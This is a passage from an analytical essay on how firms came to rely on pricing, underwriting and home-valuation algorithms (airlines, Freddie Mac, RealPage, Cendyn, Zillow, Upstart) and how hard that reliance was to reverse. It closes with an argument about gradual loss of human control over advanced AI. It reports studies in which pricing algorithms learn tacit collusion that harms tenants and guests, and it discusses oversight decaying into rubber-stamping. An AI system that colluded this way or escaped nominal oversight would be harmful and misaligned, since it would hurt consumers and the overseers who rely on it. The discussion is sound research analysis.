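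The direction of the forecast errors is more informative than their size. In the example, high-fare sales came in below the forecast on every flight, and the airline lowered the forecast each time. If the protection level, the share of high-fare sales and revenue all fell together, with no change in the market to explain it, an overseer would have good reason to suspect a feedback loop. To check, the airline needs a record of which fares were on sale when each customer booked, because ten high-fare bookings made while cheap seats were available indicate a very different level of demand from ten made after the cheap seats were gone.

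A lender's overseer would need to compare the people in the training data with everyone who applied, and watch for groups that have stopped receiving loans. This requires keeping data on refused applicants, which raises privacy concerns that Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge. That data would still not show whether those applicants would have repaid, so the lender would also need to approve some applicants at random.

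Airlines can get similar evidence by keeping the old system on some routes and comparing their revenue with that of routes using the new one. *Assessing the Impact* (2021) describes a trial of this kind that Air Canada planned for a new forecasting method. The researchers were unsure how long the trial would need to run, so they first tested the comparison on a simulated six-month trial. Covid-19 then changed the airline's flights and revenue so much that the researchers could not measure the effect of the new forecasts.

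## When many firms rely on the same model

A firm can learn from a trial like Air Canada's whether new software will pay, but not what will happen once its competitors use the same software.

In many markets, firms rely on the same model because a few suppliers serve nearly all of them. Lenders used Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's system to underwrite about two-thirds of new US mortgages in 2023, according to *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025).

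### One lender's risk and the whole market's

Suppose ten lenders each build their own default model, and each model has a 10% chance of being badly wrong in the next recession. If the errors are unrelated, one lender in ten gets into trouble on average, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. A supplier then offers a model with an 8% chance of being badly wrong. Each lender reduces its own risk by buying it. But if all ten buy it, the chance that they all get into trouble rises to 8%.

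Each lender in this example chose sensibly and is safer than before. The danger is to the market as a whole, and a lender will not find it by testing the model on its own loans.

If three lenders with unrelated models each wrongly refuse 10% of good loan applicants, only 0.1% of good applicants will be refused by all three. If the lenders share a model, 10% will be. The true difference is smaller because real models are never completely unrelated. Lenders use the same credit bureau files and similar statistics. A shared model also lets its supplier learn from more loans and correct an error for every lender at once.

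Even a model with no errors can have different effects when every firm uses it than when only one does. Suppose a family earns $5,000 a month and lenders allow debt payments of up to 36% of income, or $1,800. If one lender raises its limit to 50%, or $2,500, its customers can bid more for a house, and local prices hardly change. If every lender does so, all the bidders can offer more for the same houses, and some of the extra borrowing goes into higher prices.

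### Freddie Mac's new rules

Mortgage lenders went through a similar change in the 1990s. Freddie Mac built Loan Prospector around new, secret rules it had derived from statistics on past loans. Fannie Mae released its own system, Desktop Underwriter, at about the same time, but early versions mostly automated the company's existing manual guidelines.

Lenders worked out some of Freddie Mac's new rules from the decisions they got from its underwriting software, Loan Prospector. Manual guidelines usually limited a borrower's debt payments to 36% of income, but Loan Prospector accepted some borrowers at up to 72%. At first these borrowers generally needed something to offset the risk, such as a strong credit score or a large down payment. By 1999 Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae both appear to have accepted high debt ratios much more widely.

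Johnson and Tzur-Ilan used the difference between the two systems to separate the effect of the rules from that of automation. They identified the first users of each system from news reports and compared their lending before and after 1994, when both groups began to automate but only the Loan Prospector users got new rules.

Lenders mostly chose the system of the company they already sold loans to. A representative of Fleet Mortgage, for example, said the company started with Desktop Underwriter largely because it sold about 60% of its business to Fannie Mae. The comparison would be misleading if lenders had instead chosen Loan Prospector because they wanted to take more risk.

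Among borrowers in the same ZIP code and income group, the new rules increased the share of loans above 2.5 times income by about 2 percentage points, or roughly 10% of the average share of 22%. Borrowers at all income levels took larger loans. The effect was close to zero for loans that had to meet other rules, such as those lenders sold to Fannie Mae, which supports the view that Freddie Mac's rules caused the increase.

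Automation itself had modest effects. Compared with similar lenders outside both groups, early Loan Prospector users closed loans about four days sooner and refused applicants about 11 days sooner.

### From larger loans to higher house prices

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan then compared house prices across ZIP codes. Prices rose by an extra 1.8% between 1993 and 1996 where early users of Loan Prospector had a market share 4.4 percentage points higher. Before 1994, prices in these places had moved much as they did elsewhere. Early use of Desktop Underwriter had no measurable effect on prices, so Loan Prospector's rules, rather than automation itself, seem to have caused the increase.

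The price effect looks large for the amount of extra lending. The average loan from a lender using Loan Prospector grew by about 2.5%, so if lenders with another 4.4% of the market adopted it, their larger loans would add only about 0.1% to local mortgage lending. These lenders also refused fewer applicants, and Johnson and Tzur-Ilan suggest that buyers who saw prices rising may have expected further increases. Still, something else may have been raising prices in the same places.

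To estimate the national effect, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan applied the local result to all the lenders that adopted either system later. They counted Desktop Underwriter from 1997, when Fannie Mae added similar rules. The calculation implies that the systems raised US house prices by 16% between 1993 and 2005. They assumed that later adopters affected prices as much as the first ones did, and that lenders could fund larger loans without interest rates rising.

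These estimates have changed a good deal between drafts. *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2024) attributed over two-thirds of the growth in real US house prices from 1993 to 2002 to the new rules. *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) gave different figures for lending and time saved.

| Draft | Increase in lending at high loan-to-income ratios | Time saved | Implied rise in US house prices |
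|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | about 30% | up to a week | about 23%, 1993–2002 |
| December 2025 | 17% | about 2 days | "a large share" of growth in the boom |
| Spring 2026 | about 10% | about 4 days | 16%, 1993–2005 |

All three drafts conclude that the rules raised prices and that faster processing mattered much less. But the estimate of the increase in high-ratio lending fell by two-thirds in two years, so the national figure is a rough guess.

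Foote, Loewenstein and Willen agree that automated underwriting relaxed limits on debt relative to income, but they do not agree that this affected house prices much in the 1990s. The limits had added little to predictions of default, so the new models gave them less weight. According to *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting*, a version of their paper, the change helped more people own homes and encouraged landlords to convert rental properties into owner-occupied housing. A family that buys a house it would otherwise have rented adds little to total demand for housing, which could explain why prices hardly moved.

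Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that this conclusion rests partly on two mistaken assumptions. One is that lenders adopted the systems as soon as they came out, but lenders ran less than a quarter of eligible loans through them in the first half of 1997. The other is that any price effect would show up mainly in low-income areas, but borrowers at every income level took larger loans.

The reply is convincing on the points it covers, but it does not establish the 16% figure. The two sides also partly agree, since Foote and colleagues think the systems may have let the 2000s boom grow larger. Once buyers expected prices to keep rising, the relaxed limits let them borrow enough to act on that belief.

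### Counties that shared a system

When lenders share a system, a change in its rules affects all of them at once. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan tested whether this made house prices in different counties move together. For each pair of counties, they multiplied the market share of early Loan Prospector users in one county by their share in the other, and subtracted the part that came from the same lender operating in both. They then compared how closely prices in the two counties moved together before and after the lenders adopted the system.

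Prices moved together more closely in counties with more shared use, though the typical effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in shared use raised the correlation by about 0.01, where 1 means that prices move in perfect step. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also describe two counties where different Loan Prospector users each have 10% of the market. The implied increase in that example is 0.27, but it requires a rise of about 26 standard deviations in shared use, which is far beyond most of the data.

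Sharing Desktop Underwriter did not have this effect in the data through 1998, but it did once the data included 1999 to 2003, after Fannie Mae had adopted rules like Freddie Mac's. This suggests that prices moved together because lenders received the same new rules, not simply because they had automated their underwriting.

These results concern shared rules rather than shared errors, but an error in the rules would have spread in the same way. A lender would also have had trouble noticing it, because its results would have looked normal compared with those of other users.

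### What shared software cost tenants

In rental housing, the main concern is that shared software weakens competition. If one apartment building raises its rent by 1%, demand for its apartments falls by about 4.8%. If all buildings do the same, demand falls by only about 1.9%, because tenants can no longer avoid the increase by moving to another building. Software that maximized its users' combined profits would therefore recommend higher rents than software that maximized each landlord's profits separately.

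Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to find out which of these the software had been doing. They collected information on which management companies used pricing software and combined it with rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the apartment buildings in their data used such software.

There is good evidence for the industry's defense that its software tracks demand better. From 2008 to 2010, during the recession and its aftermath, buildings with the software charged lower rents than comparable buildings without it and filled more apartments. In the recovery, from 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and filled fewer. If the software only kept rents high, buildings using it would not have charged less than comparable buildings in the downturn.

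Landlords also charged more and had more empty apartments where many of their neighbors used the same software, which better tracking of demand does not fully explain. The share of neighbors using a competing product made no significant difference. Calder-Wang and Kim acknowledge that rising costs shared by many landlords could produce a similar pattern, so they also modeled how renters in ten cities choose apartments. They used the model to test whether rents were more consistent with landlords maximizing their own profits or the combined profits of everyone using the same software. The combined-profit explanation fit better, both for users of RealPage's YieldStar and for users of its rival Lease Rent Options before RealPage bought it in 2017. They found no significant sign of coordination between users of the two products.

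They estimate that the difference averaged $25 a month per apartment in 2019, across about 4.2 million apartments. They give a total of about $1.5 billion a year, although those numbers multiply to about $1.26 billion. Slides by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) from the same month put the monthly figure at $53.

White House economists had produced a higher estimate in December 2024. They concluded that coordination through pricing software raised rents by an average of $70 a month in buildings that used it and cost renters more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by the housing advocacy group NLIHC.

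The method in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) starts from the two falls in demand given above for a 1% increase in rent, 4.8% and 1.9%, and moves from the first toward the second as more apartments use the software. If a quarter of apartments used it, demand would fall by about 4.1% for each 1% increase in rent. By the textbook formula for the most profitable price, a landlord whose costs are $1,200 per apartment would then charge about $1,590 instead of $1,517.

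This calculation estimates what it would cost if users of the software coordinated, but does not test whether they do. It is also not independent of Calder-Wang and Kim's work, since it takes both responses from an earlier version of their study. The Council acknowledged that its method ignores how landlords outside the arrangement might respond, for example by adding apartments.

Both the $25 estimate and the one in the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) are designed to isolate the cost of coordination, not to measure the software's total effect on rents. Neither includes the savings of a tenant who paid less in 2009 because the software reacted quickly to the recession.

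Critics also question whether landlords would have gained much from coordinating. A PYMNTS article drawing on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol points out that most apartment buildings are nearly full. A tenant who leaves because of a rent increase may find no vacancy next door, so the neighboring landlord gains little from the increase and has little to offer in return. This could explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is small.

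Another possibility is that landlords with better information about the market charge more without coordinating. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, try to separate the effect of information from that of coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithms and call their results "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing". Their test shows that a model in which landlords maximize combined profits fits the data better than one in which they maximize separate profits, but it doesn't show that landlords or their software pursued combined profits.

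### The casino-hotel cases

US antitrust law depends heavily on whether competitors made an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Hotels violate it if they agree to follow the same pricing software, even if each can override the prices, but generally not if they separately decide to buy the same software.

Guests sued casino-hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City over software from the same company, Cendyn. The Las Vegas guests lost in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in August 2025. They had argued that many separate software licenses, followed by higher prices, were enough to violate antitrust law. They had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves, and they did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's private data to set another's prices.

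Judge Bea (2025), in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, rejected this argument for the court. If several hotels hire the same market research firm and learn that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for late checkout, but they still have reason to compete. The hotels in the case had also adopted the software over about ten years, beginning with Caesars in 2004. Bea noted that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared confidential data among its clients, and he left open what would happen if a hotel gave a supplier binding power over its prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

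Several lower courts had also dismissed claims about pricing software, as Covington's *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026) explains. On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City suit in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). The guests allege that each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its private prices and occupancy, knowing that its competitors did the same, and that the software used all of this data to recommend prices to each hotel.

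The judges found it suspicious that hotels with casinos had not cut their rates. An empty room costs a casino-hotel more than it costs an ordinary hotel, because the missing guest would also have gambled. Yet according to the complaint, the hotels together rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Inflation and the pandemic could account for some of this, but at this stage the court only had to decide whether the allegations, if true, made an agreement plausible.

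Both complaints cite a claim that hotels accepted 90% of the software's recommendations. Bea wrote that hotels might do so because they trusted the software or found it convenient. The Third Circuit treated the same figure as evidence of an agreement, particularly because staff allegedly needed special permission to override a price and Cendyn allegedly scored hotels on how often they overrode prices. The court gave little weight to the hotels' formal right to set their own prices.

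As with RealPage, an acceptance rate cannot show whether a hotel is deferring out of habit or keeping its side of a bargain, because it would accept most recommendations in either case. The difference is in what the hotel expects of its competitors, and the most important allegation in the Atlantic City case is that each hotel knew the others would not undercut it. The 90% figure also comes from Cendyn's own marketing.

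Baker McKenzie's *United States Third Circuit revives algorithmic pricing case* (2026) stresses that the ruling does not decide how the software worked or whether any hotel broke the law. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a potential conflict between the two appeals courts, which could bring the issue back to the Supreme Court. But the two decisions may be compatible, since the Atlantic City guests alleged pooled data and an agreement, and the Las Vegas guests in the end alleged neither. For now, a firm that buys the same pricing software as its competitors takes a fairly small legal risk if the supplier keeps each client's data separate. The risk is much larger if the supplier pools private data and the firm knows that its competitors follow the resulting prices.

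### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Competitors can share either data or software without sharing the other. Landlords could exchange private rents by telephone and still set prices by hand, while the Las Vegas hotels apparently used the same software without sharing data. A ban on pooling private data would not prevent shared software from making the same mistake for every firm or following a rule that avoids price cuts.

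Prices might also rise when competitors share neither. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day when both charge a high price and $6 when both charge a low one. A seller that undercuts the other earns $15 that day. If the other seller's software responds by charging the low price for the next three days, the first seller earns $33 over the four days, instead of the $40 it would have earned by keeping its price high. Software that learns by trial and error could learn that price cuts reduce earnings, even if the sellers never communicate and no one intends it.

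Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in 2020 simulations that pricing algorithms can learn to charge more than competition would allow and to punish price cuts. Calder-Wang and Kim list many later simulations with similar results under various assumptions. They also cite Kühn and Tadelis (2018) and Schwalbe (2019), who argue that practical obstacles may prevent this in real markets. Better forecasts could also make high prices harder to sustain. Miklós-Thal and Tucker, whom the Third Circuit cites, found that a seller who can predict strong demand has more to gain from undercutting competitors then.

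The best field evidence comes from German gas stations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that prices rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms in markets with two competing stations, but not in markets with only one. If the algorithms had simply been better at finding the most profitable price, they should have raised prices at stations without competitors too. The result suggests that the algorithms weakened competition, although it does not show how.

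Such behavior would probably be legal in the United States. The Sherman Act requires an agreement, and as Bea noted, competitors may knowingly match each other's prices without one. A station owner might not even know that the software had stopped competing, since the owner would see only higher profits.

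## What happened when conditions changed and firms tried to step back in

A firm has little reason to switch off software that is raising its profits, and may find it hard to switch off software that is losing money. Reversibility is a firm's ability to notice that a system is failing, stop it and make the decisions some other way. The pandemic and its aftermath tested all three at once, because travel, house prices and loan repayments stopped following their usual patterns.

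### Zillow becomes a buyer

In April 2018 Zillow, which had published its Zestimates since 2006, began buying homes through a new business, Zillow Offers. It used software to make quick cash offers, then lightly renovated the homes and resold them. Gudigantala and Mehrotra (2024) report in a teaching case, *When Strength Turns Into Weakness*, that Zillow bought 686 homes that year. Rich Barton, a co-founder who returned as chief executive in February 2019, wanted $20 billion in annual revenue within three to five years, which meant buying about 5,000 homes a month. Zillow bought 6,512 homes in 2019 and 4,162 in 2020, when it briefly stopped buying at the start of the pandemic.

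Zillow planned to earn fees and sell services such as title insurance, without making or losing much on the house itself. It aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even. In a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire, management said it wanted to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker". To do this, Zillow had to forecast accurately what a home would sell for three to six months later.

At first, Zillow employees helped set the price of each home. According to the investors' complaint, as summarized in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022), a pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate, and models then estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. Zillow had more than 100 pricing analysts, according to *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021).

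In February 2021 Zillow turned the Zestimates of more than 500,000 homes in 20 markets into standing cash offers. "We're willing to back it with cash," said Stan Humphries, the company's chief analytics officer. Software alone produced the offers, though an inspector visited after an owner accepted, according to Claims Journal's *Zillow’s Price Estimates Are Now Cash Offers in Homebuying Push*.

### From too much profit to a large loss

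That spring, house prices rose faster than Zillow's models predicted, so it resold homes at a much larger profit than planned. But it was behind on its purchase target and losing ground to its main competitor, Opendoor. Zillow responded with Project Ketchup, a plan to catch up by offering more than its algorithm and analysts estimated the homes were worth. It bought 3,805 homes and sold 2,086 in the second quarter, then bought 9,680 and sold only 3,032 in the third.

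Price growth then slowed. On October 18 Zillow confirmed that it would sign no new purchases for the rest of the year, and blamed a backlog of renovations. KeyBanc found that Zillow had listed two-thirds of a sample of its homes below what it paid, by an average of 4.5%. In Austin, Bank of America found an average gap of 7%, as Fortune (2021) reported.

On November 2 Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff. In its results for the quarter, Zillow (2021) wrote down its homes by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it had yet to take over. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax that quarter.

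Barton told investors that Zillow had been "unable to predict future pricing of homes" accurately enough to run the business safely, according to Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021). Zillow had gone from gaining 5.76% on each home in the second quarter to expecting a loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. On the same earnings call, published by Zillow (2021), Barton said the company could have solved its forecasting problems in most markets, but that it would have had to grow much larger to offer competitive prices, and an error of this size could then have endangered the whole company.

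### Whether staff could still change the price

Gudigantala and Mehrotra write that under Project Ketchup, Zillow prevented its pricing experts from modifying the algorithm's estimates and asked the experts to stop questioning them. Parker and Putzier, whose reporting they draw on, give a slightly different account, in which analysts kept suggesting prices but Zillow had changed the system to raise them automatically. One add-on, the "gross pricing overlay", could add up to 7%. Several current and former employees said that when staff complained about the prices, managers mostly ignored them or told them the model was working as intended.

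In a lawsuit over Zillow's statements about the business, investors alleged that the overlays raised offers by an average of 4% to 8% from about June to August 2021. Zillow acknowledged that it had not relied only on algorithms, but argued that the overlays were not really different from other adjustments to its pricing models. At that stage of the case, the judge had to accept the investors' version, in which the overlays were human decisions.

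The evidence suggests that analysts had no part in the standing offers, and that on other homes they kept a formal role but lost control of the final price, largely to senior managers. Zillow's managers trusted the software enough to remove some of the human checks on it, but then raised its prices themselves on thousands of homes. The popular account of a company that trusted its algorithm too much is therefore only half right. An analyst who overrode a price had at least looked at the house, whereas the managers' overlay applied a judgment about the whole market without anyone looking at the house again.

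Zillow has agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the investor lawsuit, according to *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit over failed home-flipping* (Bishop, 2026). The deal, which a court still has to approve, would avoid a trial that might have shown which description was right. Zillow's defense was that it had claimed only to be making progress on its models, and that press and analyst reports had already described its forecasting difficulties seven times, according to *Heavy-hitters back Zillow’s SCOTUS petition in securities case* (Real Estate News, 2026).

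### Why a buyer ends up with the homes it overvalued

Even without an overlay, a company that buys homes at its own estimates will tend to overpay. Mind Matters (2021) points out that owners know more about their homes than the algorithm does and can take advantage of its mistakes, so even an unbiased algorithm's errors don't cancel out.

Suppose 300 homes are each worth $400,000. The software values 100 of them at $380,000, 100 at $400,000 and 100 at $420,000, so it is right on average. Each owner knows what the home is worth and will sell for that much or more.

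| What the company offers | Homes it buys | Average overpayment | Total overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its estimate minus $20,000 | 100 | $0 | $0 |
| Its estimate | 200 | $10,000 | $2 million |
| Its estimate plus $20,000 | 300 | $20,000 | $6 million |

The company buys the homes it undervalued only if it raises its offers, and then it pays even more for the rest. Adding 5% to every offer increases purchases by half and triples the loss. Refused offers don't affect the company's profits, so a manager who looks only at the homes it bought may conclude that the software overvalues all homes.

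Real sellers give the buyer some margin because they value a quick sale. In *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) found that home-buying companies, including Zillow and Opendoor, paid 3.6% less than other buyers for similar homes, or about $9,000 on a typical sale. The companies earned their lowest returns on homes that were hard to price from recorded facts, and avoided the hardest quarter altogether. One would expect this if owners were selling them homes with faults the software could not detect.

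Amit Seru, one of the researchers, said Zillow had been less careful. He thought it had started buying more unusual homes and had bid more for standard ones than its own model predicted they were worth (Kiger 2021, *Flip Flop*).

Zillow's published accuracy figures were little protection, because they were based on comparing a home's sale price with its Zestimate on the day of the sale. Zillow Offers had to predict the price months ahead, often for a home that wasn't on the market yet.

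### A target, a backlog and a turning market

Zillow's explanation, that the market became unpredictable, is partly right. Homes it sold in the second quarter earned 5.76%. If prices had kept rising as fast, an overlay of about 6% would have reduced that to roughly zero, which is what Zillow wanted. The overlay may have begun as a reasonable correction to models that lagged the market, much like the airline analysts' inflated forecasts. When price growth slowed, the same 6% became an overpayment, about equal to the loss Zillow then expected.

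But Opendoor and Offerpad faced the same market and also lost money that quarter, and neither had to close. By September they had begun to buy less and lower their prices, according to an analysis by the real estate strategist Mike DelPrete that Parker and Putzier cite. The typical price Zillow paid in Phoenix rose from $351,000 in May to $475,000, although some of that increase could reflect larger homes. Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, told investors that Zillow had decided to speed up its purchases while its models were failing to keep up with prices.

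Renovation delays made the losses worse. Investors alleged that Zillow had cut what it paid contractors, who then refused jobs. Labor was also scarce everywhere in 2021. The delays meant that Zillow would have to sell homes bought in summer during winter, when the market is usually weaker. But Zillow attributed the $304 million write-down to paying more for homes than it later expected to sell them for, so the delays were probably a secondary cause.

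Zillow's purchase target best explains the scale of the failure. The market's turn made the prices wrong, but Zillow lost so much because it bought more homes in that quarter than in the previous five combined.

Zillow Offers might have failed even with more human review. The Real Deal's *Humans vs machines* describes how a competitor, RedfinNOW, had specialists review every offer and inspectors visit every home. Redfin closed RedfinNOW a year after Zillow Offers shut down.

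### How reversible Zillow Offers was

Zillow was slow to act on the problem. Buchak and colleagues found that companies like Zillow resold about half of their homes within three months and three-quarters within six, so the full results of a price change in June would not be known until the end of the year. But there were earlier signs, since staff had objected to the prices and anyone could compare a home's asking price with what Zillow had paid for it, as KeyBanc did in October.

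Zillow could readily pause new purchases, as it had in 2020, but when it did so again in October 2021, it had already signed contracts for thousands of homes. Its stock of homes kept growing after the pause, and it expected to need until the middle of 2022 to sell most of them.

Zillow also had no good alternative to the software. It still employed people who could value a house, but owners sold to it because it was fast. In simulations by Buchak and colleagues, a company that valued homes perfectly but slowly had almost no customers. Zillow could stop relying on the software only by leaving the business, which it could afford to do because its advertising division was earning $130 million a quarter.

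### Airlines without a useful booking history

Airlines noticed immediately that forecasts based on past bookings were useless. On April 14, 2020, US airport checkpoints screened about 87,500 people, 96% fewer than a year earlier.

The bad forecasts did little harm at first, because seat limits matter only when a flight might fill up. In the earlier example of Littlewood's rule, the airline expects about 50 passengers at $400 and holds 55 seats for them. Suppose the aircraft has 100 seats, and demand falls to 5 passengers at $400 and 20 at $160. The airline's forecast of $400 passengers is now ten times too high, but the error costs it nothing because it still offers 45 seats at $160 and turns nobody away.

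When passengers return, software that has learned from the empty flights may forecast only 5 high-fare passengers and hold 6 seats for them. If demand at $400 goes back to 50 and there are enough discount customers to fill the plane, the airline sells 94 discount seats and earns $17,440. With its old forecast, it would have earned $27,200. To prevent this, an analyst has to remove the pandemic months from the data or raise the forecasts by hand. An airline that forecasts from two years of bookings would have needed such corrections well into 2023.

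Airlines have disclosed little about which forecasts their analysts replaced or for how long. Senior management made the decisions that passengers could see. Delta kept middle seats empty until the end of April 2021, and Southwest capped seat sales on each flight until the end of November 2020. An optimizer would have sold those seats to anyone who offered more than the bid price, because its target did not include passengers' fear of infection.

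Revenue management was the easiest of these systems to reverse. Bookings arrive every day, so an analyst can see within days or weeks that a flight is filling too early and close the cheap fares on the remaining seats. The airline can also avoid repeating a mistake on the next flight. Staffing was the weak point, though. American, for example, cut its management and support staff by about 30% in 2020, just when airlines needed more people who could forecast without the software.

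### Credit scores during payment relief

FICO scores, lenders' main measure of credit risk, rose from an average of 703 in 2019 to 710 in 2020 and 714 in 2021, even though US unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020. Some of the improvement was real, because many households received government payments, spent less and paid down their credit cards. But the CARES Act, the relief law of March 2020, generally required lenders that let borrowers skip payments to keep reporting their accounts as current if they had been current before. A borrower who lost a job and skipped payments with the lender's permission could therefore have the same record as one who had never missed a payment.

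Suppose 1,000 applicants have a score that normally implies a 4% default rate. If 150 of them are relying on payment relief and each have a 30% chance of default, the group will have 79 defaults, or 7.9%. That is above the break-even rate of about 7% in the earlier lending examples, so a lender that trusts the score will lose money, as with the subprime loans.

Lenders tightened their requirements without waiting for defaults to rise. In April 2020 JPMorgan Chase began requiring a score of at least 700 and a 20% down payment for most new mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac cut the maximum age of income documents from four months to 60 days. Checking recent proof of income takes more work than applying a higher score cut-off, but it can distinguish between applicants with the same score.

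Most of the defaults that lenders feared did not happen in 2020 and 2021, partly because of the relief. The tighter rules therefore probably turned away many people who would have repaid, but lenders could not have known that in April 2020. Banks could step back in easily because executives could still change a cut-off in a day and underwriters still knew how to check an income.

### Upstart in 2022

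Upstart uses machine learning to assess loan applicants for partner banks, and investors then buy many of the loans. Its model uses far more information than a traditional credit score, and it approves most loans without human involvement. The company grew quickly while defaults were unusually low. By 2022, government support had ended, inflation and interest rates were rising, and more of its borrowers were falling behind.

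The number of loans made through Upstart fell from about 465,000 in the first quarter of 2022 to about 154,000 in the fourth. The company lost $109 million that year, after a profit of $135 million in 2021. Investors wanted higher returns to cover higher interest rates and the risk of default, and many applicants would not or could not borrow at the resulting rates. The drop in lending is therefore poor evidence of how badly the model performed.

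Upstart maintained that its model still separated safer borrowers from riskier ones, and that the economy had raised defaults for everyone. Both claims can be true. If borrowers with predicted default rates of 4%, 5% and 6% actually default at 6%, 7.5% and 9%, the model has ranked them perfectly, but a lender that breaks even at a 7% default rate will lose money on two of the three groups. Lenders need accurate default rates as well as an accurate ranking, and those rates depend on the economy, which lenders can't predict from a loan application. In 2023 Upstart began publishing an index of how much economic conditions were adding to defaults.

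Most of the reduction in Upstart's lending came from outside banks and investors, who could refuse to fund more loans without having to understand its model. Upstart could delay the effect only by funding loans with its own money, and the loans on its balance sheet rose from about $250 million to about $600 million in the first quarter of 2022. When it disclosed this in May, its shares fell by more than half in a day.

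### The cost of finding out late

| System | When results arrive | Who could stop it | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline seat control | Within days or weeks | Analysts, one flight at a time | Forecasts and limits set by hand |
| Zillow Offers | Over three to six months or more | Senior managers, except for homes under contract | Slower valuations that few sellers would wait for |
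| Bank credit scoring | Over months or years | Credit executives | Higher cut-offs and income checks |
| Upstart's lending model | Over months or years | Banks and investors that supplied the money | Banks' own lending methods |

Slow results are dangerous mainly when a firm makes many large commitments while waiting for them. Banks also had to wait to see whether borrowers repaid, but they tightened their rules before they knew. Zillow did the reverse and bought about 3,200 homes a month in the third quarter. The write-downs came to about $30,000 per home, by Kiger's account, so each month's delay in stopping cost Zillow nearly $100 million.

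Zillow could have limited its losses without better forecasts. If it had tried the overlay on 500 homes and waited for most of them to sell, losing $30,000 on each would have cost it $15 million. It would also have missed its purchase target for the year.

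## Whether these cases predict what firms will do with advanced AI

Zillow had a purchase target to meet and a competitor to catch, and firms that adopt advanced AI will often be in the same position. An argument that they will come to defer to it, and then find it hard to stop, could run as follows:

1. Each time a firm hands a decision to a system, it measures a gain for itself.
2. Firms adopt systems before they understand them.
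3. Reviewing a system's decisions costs so much that human checks become nominal.
4. The system's failures appear late or fall on people outside the firm.
5. Competitors and business partners make it costly to go back.
6. Firms will adopt advanced AI under the same conditions.

A prediction of widespread deference needs only four of the six claims, because a firm could defer to AI even if failures were obvious and going back was easy. A prediction that firms will be unable to recover control also needs the claims that failures are noticed late and that deference is hard to reverse. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the probability would be 41% for widespread deference and 26% for lasting loss of control. The claims are probably related, since a firm that cannot afford to review decisions will also tend to learn of failures late, and this would bring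 the two figures closer together.

### How well the claims fit the cases

Many firms had evidence of a gain before they came to rely on a system, as Zara did from its pilot. But many mortgage lenders adopted credit scores because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wanted them, and Zillow expanded its home buying in pursuit of a profit it never made. The prospect of a gain was not always enough, either. None of the nine European hotels let the software set their prices, though they would probably have earned more if they had.

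Firms usually understood the method they adopted but learned only later how it behaved in practice. Freddie Mac studied credit scores before asking lenders to use them, but hotels adopted bid prices before Talluri and van Ryzin worked out when they fail. Advanced AI is a harder case because even its developers cannot fully explain how a model reaches an answer.

The claim that human checks become a formality has the most evidence against it. The hotel managers copied most large price changes, but Zara's managers often departed from the software's advice, and analysts at US Airways increased revenue. Overloaded staff sometimes ignored the software instead of following it, so the effort of reviewing a system's decisions predicts deference mainly where those decisions take effect unless somebody objects.

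AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only giving advice, often work that way. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that if an agent asks for approval at every step, its overseers may begin to approve by habit. The paper suggests making oversight take some mental effort, and warns against keeping people in the process merely to take the blame for decisions they do not control.

Failures that appeared late or hurt people outside the firm were much more common in credit and housing than in air travel. Loan defaults took months or years to appear, and tenants paid for any coordination between landlords. An airline can notice many of its mistakes within weeks. Zillow, however, bore much of its own loss, and its staff objected while it was still buying homes.

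A mortgage lender that sold its loans to Fannie Mae could not easily go back to its old methods. But Delta and JPMorgan Chase corrected or overruled their systems in 2020 without abandoning them, and Zillow abandoned its system only by leaving the business. These cases suggest that firms will rarely give up optimizers for good, though they may still be able to correct them.

### From individual handovers to a loss of control

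Some researchers think many individually reasonable handovers could add up to a loss of human control over society. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made an influential version of this argument in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He argued that an AI catastrophe would probably not begin with one malicious system suddenly overpowering everyone.

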